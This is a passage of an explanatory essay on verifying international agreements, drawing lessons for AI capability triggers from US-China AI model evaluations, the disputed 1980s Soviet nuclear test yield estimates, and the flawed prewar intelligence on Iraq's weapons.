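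CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, was easier to dismiss. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and declared that American AI dominates. A tester who avoided that language might have found the same gaps. But cost and adoption matter more to customers and investors than to people worried about danger, and including them suited a government that wanted to sell American models.

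Critics in Washington also have a different worry about politics at CAISI. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked why the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also complained that the researcher Collin Burns had lost his job as its head after four days, which many people attributed to the administration's hostility toward his former employer. The centre has since changed its name to CAISSI, and NIST now writes "super intelligence" instead of "AI", following the president's usage. The newest Chinese model on its list is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

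### Suspicion of each other's motives

An agreement to slow AI down would require each government to believe that the other's warnings about danger are sincere, and there is little sign of this. In September the Chinese site Huxiu published *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a translation of an American think tank's report on the security risks of Chinese AI. The editors' introduction says that the various "security threats" are ultimately a means of lobbying the American state to suppress China, and asks readers to treat the report critically, as a guide to how Americans think and not as a statement of fact.

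Chinese readers can find support for this view in what American companies write. Anthropic says that it has consistently supported export controls "to help maintain America's lead in AI". When a company with that aim also calls for a pause, Chinese readers have a reason to ask whether the pause would preserve the lead. Anthropic may sincerely want both the lead and the pause, but a reader in Beijing could not tell that from its arguments for a pause.

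American officials doubt China in much the same way. When Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing AI in a May 2025 interview, he asked whether China would pause too. In a report, the House Homeland Security Committee calls the free release of Chinese model weights a deliberate effort to make other countries dependent, so it would probably suspect that a Chinese offer to slow down was meant to slow America.

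### Theft and danger are different charges

All the charges described here concern theft, unfair competition or the motives behind them. Anthropic warns that distilled models are likely to lose their safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons, but it does not claim that any Chinese model has reached an agreed level of danger, and no such level exists. Distillation could still matter to an agreement on triggers, because a laboratory that trains its model on a stronger model's answers needs less computation and so could gain dangerous abilities while staying under a compute threshold.

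An accusation that China had crossed a trigger would also reverse what each government now says about Chinese AI. American officials often say that China is behind. On the day the advisory came out, Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". China's Commerce Ministry says that some Chinese models lead the world. If Washington made the accusation, it would have to argue that a Chinese system was dangerously advanced, and Beijing would have to argue that it was not. Chinese officials could then quote years of American statements that China is behind, and American officials could quote the ministry.

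## How did the United States come to overstate Soviet nuclear test yields?

No government has yet accused another of crossing an AI capability trigger, but for much of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on nuclear tests of 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from ground motion recorded far outside the Soviet Union, and their method made the tests look larger than they were. Seismologists had explained the error in the 1970s, but the government kept making the accusation until 1990.

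### The 150-kiloton limit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. One of the negotiators recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegations left the limit to the two leaders and that he had expected it to be between 100 and 300 kilotons.

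According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended a test limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure overnight because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans probably wanted 150 because it would interfere least with their own weapons programme.

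The limit did not apply until the spring of 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test their biggest new warheads first. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. They also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new device will be.

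### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismic stations around the world easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so nobody doubted that the Soviet tests had happened, whereas the alleged Chinese test of 2020 was too small for the monitoring network to identify. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed only about the size of the Soviet explosions, which seismologists estimate in two steps.

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as they pass, much as sound does in air. At each station, a seismologist measures the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, divides it by the duration of one wave cycle, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the magnitude. An increase of one unit of magnitude means a swing ten times as large.

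The seismologist then converts the magnitude into a yield, using this relationship:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants that seismologists work out from explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for differences between test sites. The American government keeps its values of A and B secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large tests in Nevada. Rearranged to match the equation above, it has A = 3.96 and B = 0.80. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada should therefore have a magnitude of about 5.7.

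Small errors in magnitude produce large errors in yield. With these constants, adding 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimated yield by a third, and adding 0.25 doubles it.

### Hot rock under Nevada

The original American formula was based on explosions of known yield in Nevada and at a French test site in the Sahara, where the rock deep underground is unusually hot. The main American site, in Nevada, lies in a region that the movement of the Earth's plates is still deforming. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, explains that the rock far below the site is hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, stable rock that transmits the waves strongly.

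The same bomb therefore produces a larger seismic magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without correcting for this bias would mistake the better transmission of seismic waves for a larger yield. Testers might similarly misjudge a foreign AI model if they had tuned their methods on their own country's models.

The United States had seen this happen with one of its own bombs. In 1965 it exploded a device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, with an announced yield of 80 kilotons. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons, which is 3.75 times too high. The size of the missing correction follows from writing the same magnitude in two ways:

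M = A + B log 80 + bias (the true yield, with the correction)

M = A + B log 300 (the Nevada formula, without it)

Subtracting one from the other gives bias = B × log (300/80) = 0.80 × 0.574, or about 0.46 units of magnitude.

This number came from Alaska, so it could not settle the Soviet case alone, but Evernden and Marsh describe several independent ways to measure the bias at Semipalatinsk. One uses Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and are hardly affected by the hot rock below. For 33 Soviet tests, yields calculated from P waves with the Nevada formula were three to four times higher than yields calculated from Rayleigh waves, and a correction of 0.45 removed the discrepancy. Hot rock also slows P waves, and a comparison of arrival times gave the same correction. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, published in 1984 by Lynn Sykes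 and Ines Cifuentes, also found a large bias.

Seismologists used different estimates of the bias. Sykes (1991) later put it at 0.3 to 0.4 for explosions in the same type of rock, and at 0.4 to 0.5 in practice, because most Nevada tests took place in softer rock (*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*).

### Half a correction

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Jimmy Carter's administration, which took office in 1977, protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. That year the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested,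 because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

This was a reasonable choice if the only danger was missing a violation. But it also raised the false alarm rate, because lawful explosions near the limit would now tend to look like violations.

Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2. The table uses their Nevada formula and applies different corrections to a magnitude of 6.2, about the level of the largest Soviet tests after 1978.

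| Bias correction | Where the figure comes from | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | American practice before 1977 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | Official value from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Low end of Evernden and Marsh's range | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's preferred value for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

Official estimates will have differed from these because the official formula was secret. But every row uses the same recorded waves, and the estimate falls from more than four times the limit to slightly above it.

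Even with the full correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Soviet tests since 1978. They did not treat this as proof of cheating, because they thought small errors in the formula or differences in the local rock would probably explain it, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

### The charge of "likely" violation

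On 23 January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a list of Soviet breaches of arms agreements, which said that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the testing limit (Reagan Library, 1984). This was more cautious than the rest of the list, which said that the Soviet Union "is violating" the treaty against biological weapons and had "almost certainly" violated the treaty limiting missile defences. Reagan repeated the testing charge in February 1985 and March 1987.

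By 1987 Reagan's officials were evenly divided. The physicist David Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls the vote in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department thought the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit on test yields, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan sided with the first three, and Congress received their finding.

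The best argument for the charge compared Soviet tests with one another, so it did not depend on the size of the bias. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, pointed out that the larger Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. Both groups took place at the same site, so any error caused by the rock would affect them equally. If the later tests were within the 150-kiloton limit, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years, by the paper's count, testing at less than half the limit, which the paper found hard to believe. If instead the early tests were at the limit, the later ones were at about 300 kilotons. The paper also argued that the Soviet Union could not have deployed its new warheads, which were much more powerful than 150 kilotons, without testing above the limit.

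There were other explanations. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had also been small in the two years before the limit applied, and that yields there might have risen later because the Soviet Union moved high-yield testing from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. As for the warheads, both countries had been free to test at full yield until 1976. The director of Livermore, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, told Congress in 1987 that the United States had used that period to gather the data it needed for its new warheads, and normally assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

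Soviet tests before the limit also provide a check on the official correction. The CIA had used other evidence to estimate that the new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh calculated that a correction of 0.2 put five large tests at Novaya Zemlya at 600 to 800 kilotons, yields that matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kilotons. The government's seismic estimates therefore conflicted with its own intelligence until it used a larger correction.

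### What a factor of two means

Much of the argument in Congress concerned random error, which remains even when the bias correction is right. Officials said that seismic estimates had a "factor of two" uncertainty. Under that uncertainty, if a country exploded many bombs of exactly 150 kilotons, about 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

In 1987 a Defense Department witness told senators that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, since it suggested that the Soviet Union could safely test at twice the 150-kiloton limit. The chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like 150 or less is about 1 in 40. The chance that two such explosions would both look that small is 1 in 1,600, and for three it is 1 in 64,000. A cheating state would also risk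 errors in the other direction, because a 300-kiloton test is just as likely to look like 600 or more.

Random error can also make a compliant country appear to be in violation. In one of the agency's examples, a country sets off 20 bombs at exactly 150 kilotons. With a factor of two uncertainty, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will appear to be 225 kilotons or larger. An accuser who looked only at the highest estimate would almost always find an apparent violation.

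The agency therefore looked at the whole Soviet record of more than 200 tests. About ten, depending on the method, had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number appeared to be over the limit. All the estimates for both countries were within the range expected, at 90% confidence, if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

This does not prove that every Soviet test was legal, because a few explosions at 160 or 170 kilotons would produce a similar record. The agency compared the problem to a police officer using a radar gun, with an estimate of 160 kilotons being like a reading of 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone. A violation would become likely only at estimates of about 180 to 190 kilotons. The agency also gave Sykes and his colleagues' figures for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Using a correction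 of 0.35 and a different formula from Evernden and Marsh's, they calculated an average of 153 kilotons from P waves alone, and 150 when they included surface waves where available.

Some of these critics worked together. Gregory van der Vink directed the congressional study before he wrote his 1993 article with Christopher Paine, and Sykes sat on the study's advisory panel. Livermore's conclusion is harder to attribute to sympathy for a test ban, because the laboratory's scientists needed nuclear tests for their work. In February 1987 Milo Nordyke, who led Livermore's work on treaty verification, told senators that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with compliance.

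### Measuring together in 1988

The Reagan administration wanted yields measured beside the bomb, using an American technique called CORRTEX. Workers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Officials claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

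Other scientists objected that seismic methods could do as well as CORRTEX if each country let the other calibrate its site with explosions of known yield. CORRTEX also needs advance preparation at an agreed location, so it cannot find a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine report that misjudging the distance to the cable by one metre changes a CORRTEX estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

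In 1988 the two governments tried out CORRTEX together on one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, and each side measured both. They had agreed that both yields would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. In Nevada, CORRTEX, which Washington had chosen to detect Soviet violations, gave a yield of between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department said that the test complied with the limit, and the chief American negotiator said that the yield was clearly below it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, of the kind American officials had called unreliable, had put the yield at 140 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine note that the CORRTEX figures were within the method's stated error even if the yield was well below 150 kilotons. American officials had been refusing to make the same allowance for error in Soviet tests.

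The test in Kazakhstan followed on 14 September. Sykes cites a newspaper report that the American measurement beside the bomb gave 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Both fitted the formula he had already worked out from distant P waves and a bias correction, without anyone needing access to the site.

The two countries also exchanged the yields of five past tests at each site. The American government kept the data secret, and van der Vink and Paine say that it did so despite Soviet permission to publish. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many tests from before 1973. The Heritage Foundation had warned that Moscow might hand over false numbers to make its other tests look smaller. Sykes checked the published yields against a formula that he built from explosions elsewhere in the world and corrected for the rock at the Soviet site, without using the Soviet figures. The three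 largest published yields were very close to the formula's predictions. By the same formula, a 150-kiloton test at this site has a magnitude of about 6.2, for which the uncorrected Nevada formula gives a yield of 630 kilotons.

### Dropping the charge

In its first compliance report, in February 1990, President George H. W. Bush's administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. On 1 June Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed new rules that gave each side the right to inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons and to take CORRTEX measurements of any test above 50.

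In September the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation. The committee, which had access to secret intelligence, reported that better knowledge of the Soviet sites, new methods and calibration had lowered the yield estimates for both past and recent tests. The Soviet Union had either complied fully or committed a few slight violations with no clear military purpose. On 25 September the Senate unanimously consented to ratification, 16 years after Nixon signed the treaty.

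### Uncertainty or pretext?

The officials who made the charge had a serious defence. They could not independently check any yields from the Soviet site, and too large a bias correction would have hidden real violations. The Senate committee agreed that being unable to tell whether the Soviet Union had complied was reason enough to negotiate stricter rules. Without that pressure, the Soviet Union might never have opened its test site to American measurements, although it had been offering access to private American scientists since 1986.

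Soviet officials had also broken other agreements. The clearest case was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edges, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide a defence of its interior. In 1985 the American government found that the Krasnoyarsk radar's location, direction and capability violated the treaty. Hafemeister, who thought the testing charge was wrong, calls the radar a clear-cut violation, though not a militarily significant one. Pike and Rich (1984) of the Federation of American Scientists, who criticised Reagan's list, saw the radar as an isolated problem that negotiators could resolve.

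The radar was a good reason to distrust Soviet promises, since a government that has broken one treaty is more likely to have broken another. But it was not evidence of how large an explosion in Kazakhstan had been, and estimating that depended on the rock at the test site. Many of the other charges on Reagan's list concerned things that analysts could photograph or intercept. Listing them beside the testing charge made it look equally well supported, although it rested on a calculation with a disputed constant.

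Some officials also treated their own uncertainty as evidence of Soviet violations. In June 1988 a congressman asked the director of the arms control agency why he thought the violations were likely. He replied that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely". Poor measurements are a reason to improve the measurements, but they do not make a violation more or less likely.

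Van der Vink and Paine go further and charge that opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Some of the agencies that judged whether a ban was verifiable wanted to keep testing. In 1985 Gorbachev began a 19-month halt to Soviet tests and invited the United States to join, but it declined. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal by members of Congress to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. Frank Gaffney, a former Defense Department official, wrote in 1988 that colleagues who opposed a test ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because working on a method that could not monitor a ban took time away from negotiating one. The Heritage Foundation openly wanted bigger American tests, and thought that the limit would harm American security even if inspectors could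 enforce it.

These facts show that the accusers had a motive and that the delay suited them, but not that they knew the charge was false. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says the accusations "were known to be false when first made", but allows that Reagan and his cabinet secretaries may have been misinformed. The scientists who chose the small correction in 1977 were working under Carter, who wanted a complete test ban, and they published no forged records and hid no explosions. Their cautious, deliberately high estimate became misleading later, when officials treated it as the most likely one.

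Hafemeister believes that the 1987 decision was politicized to relieve the pressure on Washington to accept Gorbachev's offer. He was on the losing side of the vote, so his account of the motives warrants some caution, but later evidence supported him on the measurements. He thinks the government should not have needed an explosion measured on site to change its mind, because the geophysicists had already found the right correction.

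## Why did inspections not stop the false case about Iraq's weapons?

American officials kept up their accusation about Soviet nuclear tests partly because they could not check yields at the Soviet test site. In Iraq, inspectors could go almost anywhere. By 7 March 2003 they had told the UN Security Council that two of the main American claims about an Iraqi nuclear programme were wrong, and they had found nothing to support a third claim, about biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded thirteen days later.

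After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors worked there until 1998, when Saddam Hussein's government prevented them from doing their job. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgment, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned the next month. The most detailed account of the agencies' errors is the *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the WMD Commission, a panel that President George W. Bush appointed under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb.

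### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard aluminium alloy. Until then they had agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, according to The New York Times. Such tubes can serve as rotors in centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, and the CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for this. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought Iraq more probably wanted them for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, agreed with the Department of Energy.

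There was strong evidence that the tubes were for rockets. They had the same dimensions and alloy as the rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and fourteen other countries had used the alloy in rockets. The tubes were also poorly suited to centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one bomb a year, but it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

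The CIA was reassured by the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on conventional weapons, who judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be rocket parts. But the centre's two rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

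Analysts also explained away contrary evidence. They dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. They took the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to disprove.

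The Energy Department rejected the CIA's view of the tubes, but it weakened this dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based that judgement on other evidence, including a reported uranium deal with Niger. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the overall conclusion.

### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports of a uranium sale by Niger to Iraq. One contained the supposed text of a contract for 500 tons. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about the reports. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss trade, and he took this to mean uranium.

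The British government wrote in a dossier published on 24 September 2002 that there was intelligence that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. A week later, US intelligence agencies wrote in their estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims about Africa "highly dubious", but its dissent appeared about 60 pages away from the passage on uranium.

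Senior CIA officials had doubts about the claim too. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the agency's deputy director told senators on 2 October that the British had stretched the evidence. A few days later the CIA asked the White House to take the claim out of a speech Bush was about to give in Cincinnati. CIA director George Tenet telephoned to say the reporting was weak, and the White House removed the line.

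On 9 October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the supposed contract papers. A State Department analyst soon suspected forgery, because another paper in the bundle bore the same stamp as the contract papers and described a joint military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the major powers. The analyst's bureau offered copies to the other agencies a week later. A CIA officer apparently took a set and filed it in a vault, and the CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for the papers until January.

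Meanwhile, US officials kept using the uranium claim. On 19 December the State Department published it in a fact sheet without the qualifier "reported", because its own bureau's request to add the word arrived too late. In January the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for evidence of a nuclear programme other than the tubes, and CIA analysts offered the uranium reports. One analyst told Senate staff that he would not have put them among the best evidence, but had lowered his standard when asked what else there was.

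On 28 January Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa. Attributing the claim to Britain let him repeat what the CIA had asked his staff to drop from a speech in October. The CIA also reviewed the January speech but did not ask his staff to remove the line.

### Curveball's mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in factories on trailers came almost entirely from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him, and the Pentagon service did not try to check his story because it saw itself as only a "conduit".

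There were many warnings that Curveball's account was unreliable. An American official who met him in May 2000 found him badly hung over and speaking excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but considered some of his behaviour typical of fabricators. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that the trailers supposedly took at one site, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

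In the autumn of 2002 a German intelligence representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but warned that his service would deny this in public. The division wanted the CIA to stop relying on Curveball, but the agency's weapons analysts defended him because his reports were detailed and technically plausible. The analysts prevailed at a meeting on 19 December. The official who had called the meeting then wrote a summary that played down the doubts.

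The division chief says that he later warned Tenet and the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin. Both men deny it. The commission did not settle who was right, but it found that the criticism of Curveball became milder when it was put in writing and as it moved up the chain of command.

In the October estimate, the agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed their judgment about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. About 97% of the reporting came from one informant, Curveball, and three others had supplied one report each. The Pentagon had declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again in July.

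### From the estimate to the podium

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the estimate in September 2002, during the debate on whether to authorise war. The agencies finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. On 4 October the CIA also published a shorter white paper for the public.

The officials who prepared the white paper removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which made opinions read as facts. For example, they cut "We judge that" from the sentence "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological warfare] agents". They also added a warning that Iraq could potentially use the agents against the American homeland. The secret estimate had discussed such attacks mainly as a last resort or revenge. The official in charge told the committee that he had cut "we" for style, because it was unclear whose name the paper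 would carry.

The white paper also hid how evenly the agencies had split over the tubes. It said that "most intelligence specialists" thought they were for centrifuges, but the agencies that analyse every kind of evidence had divided two against two. The majority came from counting two more agencies, one that mainly intercepts signals and one that mainly analyses satellite images. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the white paper misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

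Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to remove weak claims from his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. His department's intelligence bureau marked 38 items in a draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and Powell's team removed or corrected 28 of them. He left out the uranium claim but kept the claims about the tubes and the mobile laboratories, acknowledging that experts disagreed about the tubes. He presented Curveball as an eyewitness and cited three supporting sources, one of whom was the known fabricator. A Pentagon official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the meetings on the speech, but did not realise that the notice concerned this source.

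| Claim | British dossier, September 2002 | American estimate, October 2002 | Powell's speech, February 2003 | Inspectors by 7 March 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes for centrifuges | Iraq sought them, but no definitive intelligence of a nuclear purpose | "Compelling evidence" of a revived programme, with two agencies dissenting | Repeated, with a mention of the disagreement | Not likely to be for centrifuges |
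| Uranium from Africa | Iraq had sought significant quantities | Iraq was "vigorously trying" to get it, with one dissent | Left out | The Niger documents were not authentic |
| Mobile biological laboratories | Iraq had developed them | Iraq had them, according to multiple sources | Described in detail, with four sources | No evidence of them |

### What the inspectors had found

On 27 January, nine days before Powell spoke, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, first reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. By then they had carried out 139 inspections, according to a UN press release published by Scoop, *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*. In February, UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reported his view that intrusive inspections could establish whether a country had a nuclear weapons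 programme even without its full cooperation.

By 7 March, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the text of ElBaradei's report that day, describes how his experts tested each claim. For the tubes, they examined design documents, purchasing records and committee minutes, and interviewed the Iraqis involved. The records showed that Iraq kept changing the tubes' specifications because its engineers had been trying since the 1980s to copy a foreign rocket from a few samples, and had adjusted the tolerances each time the project faltered. The American agencies regarded magnets that Iraq had imported as possible centrifuge parts, but the experts traced them to missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones.

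The forged contract was easier to expose. The IAEA compared it with genuine letters from Niger's government and found wrong titles, misspelt words and forged signatures. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The United States had held copies since October but did not give them to the IAEA until February, after Bush's speech to Congress.

Hans Blix led the separate UN commission that inspected for biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7* reproduces his first report on three months of inspections. Blix said his teams had looked for the mobile factories and found food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment, but no forbidden activity. In February they had visited the site in Curveball's story and found that the wall was permanent.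 They had also found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and were supervising its destruction. Missile range was almost the only thing the intelligence agencies had judged correctly about Iraq's weapons.

### Why the findings did not change the decision

Vice President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had repeatedly underestimated Iraq. American officials had for some time been treating empty sites as evidence that Iraq hid its weapons well. In a memorandum on the mobile laboratories, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the inspection body of the 1990s, "indicate they are well hidden".

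One inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence against a weapons programme, but many such inspections should make an analyst much less sure that it exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst is 90% sure that a programme exists and thinks that each inspection has a 5% chance of finding it if it does. After 50 independent inspections that find nothing, the analyst should be only about 41% sure. An analyst who expected Iraq to move everything before the inspectors arrived could remain much more confident, but would need some evidence that Iraq was doing this.

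The inspectors also could not account for all the chemical and biological weapons that Iraq had made before 1991, and Blix said that he needed months to finish. The United States had already moved a large army to the region and did not want it to wait. Under the Security Council's resolutions, Iraq had to show that it had disarmed, so Washington could treat gaps in the records as violations. Rebutting the claims about the tubes and the uranium therefore removed two arguments for the war, but its supporters could still argue that Iraq had not shown that it had disarmed.

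There was also good reason for distrust. In November 1990 the American agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s and had missed this work too. The agencies had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to 30,165.

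However, inspectors uncovered much of this once they had stronger powers. In 1991 the IAEA confronted Iraq with evidence of uranium enrichment, and Iraq admitted to a large programme. In 1995 UNSCOM showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. That evidence and the defection of Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, led Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. The record before 1991 showed the limits of visits to declared sites, so it was a poor reason to doubt the much more intrusive inspections of 2003.

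### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of weapons specialists, to search the country. The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992. It found no mobile biological factories. Two trailers that the CIA had announced as "probable" biological plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

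The team concluded that the tubes were for rockets, but some of the evidence was puzzling. Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while still trying to import tubes made to much stricter specifications. The investigators attributed this to engineers who feared their boss and tightened the specifications to look as if they were solving the rocket's problems. An analyst abroad would have had little chance of guessing this.

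They found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The only offer they found came from a Ugandan businessman, and Iraq appears to have turned it down. The British government still defended its claim, saying it came from other sources. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 judged that intelligence credible, because Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 and uranium made up most of Niger's exports. An IAEA spokesman said the same year that the agency had received no information that appeared to be based on anything other than the forged papers.

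Travel records showed that Curveball was outside Iraq in 1998, the year he claimed to have seen an accident there kill twelve workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. In 2011 he admitted that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

The investigators concluded that Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once UN sanctions ended. Only a handful of advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons, so even a well-placed spy might have missed those decisions.

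### Bad analysis or political pressure?

The official inquiries of 2004 and 2005 mostly blamed the intelligence agencies. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission reported that analysts universally denied changing a judgment under pressure. Butler found that the British dossier had left out important warnings about how thin the intelligence was, but found no deliberate distortion.

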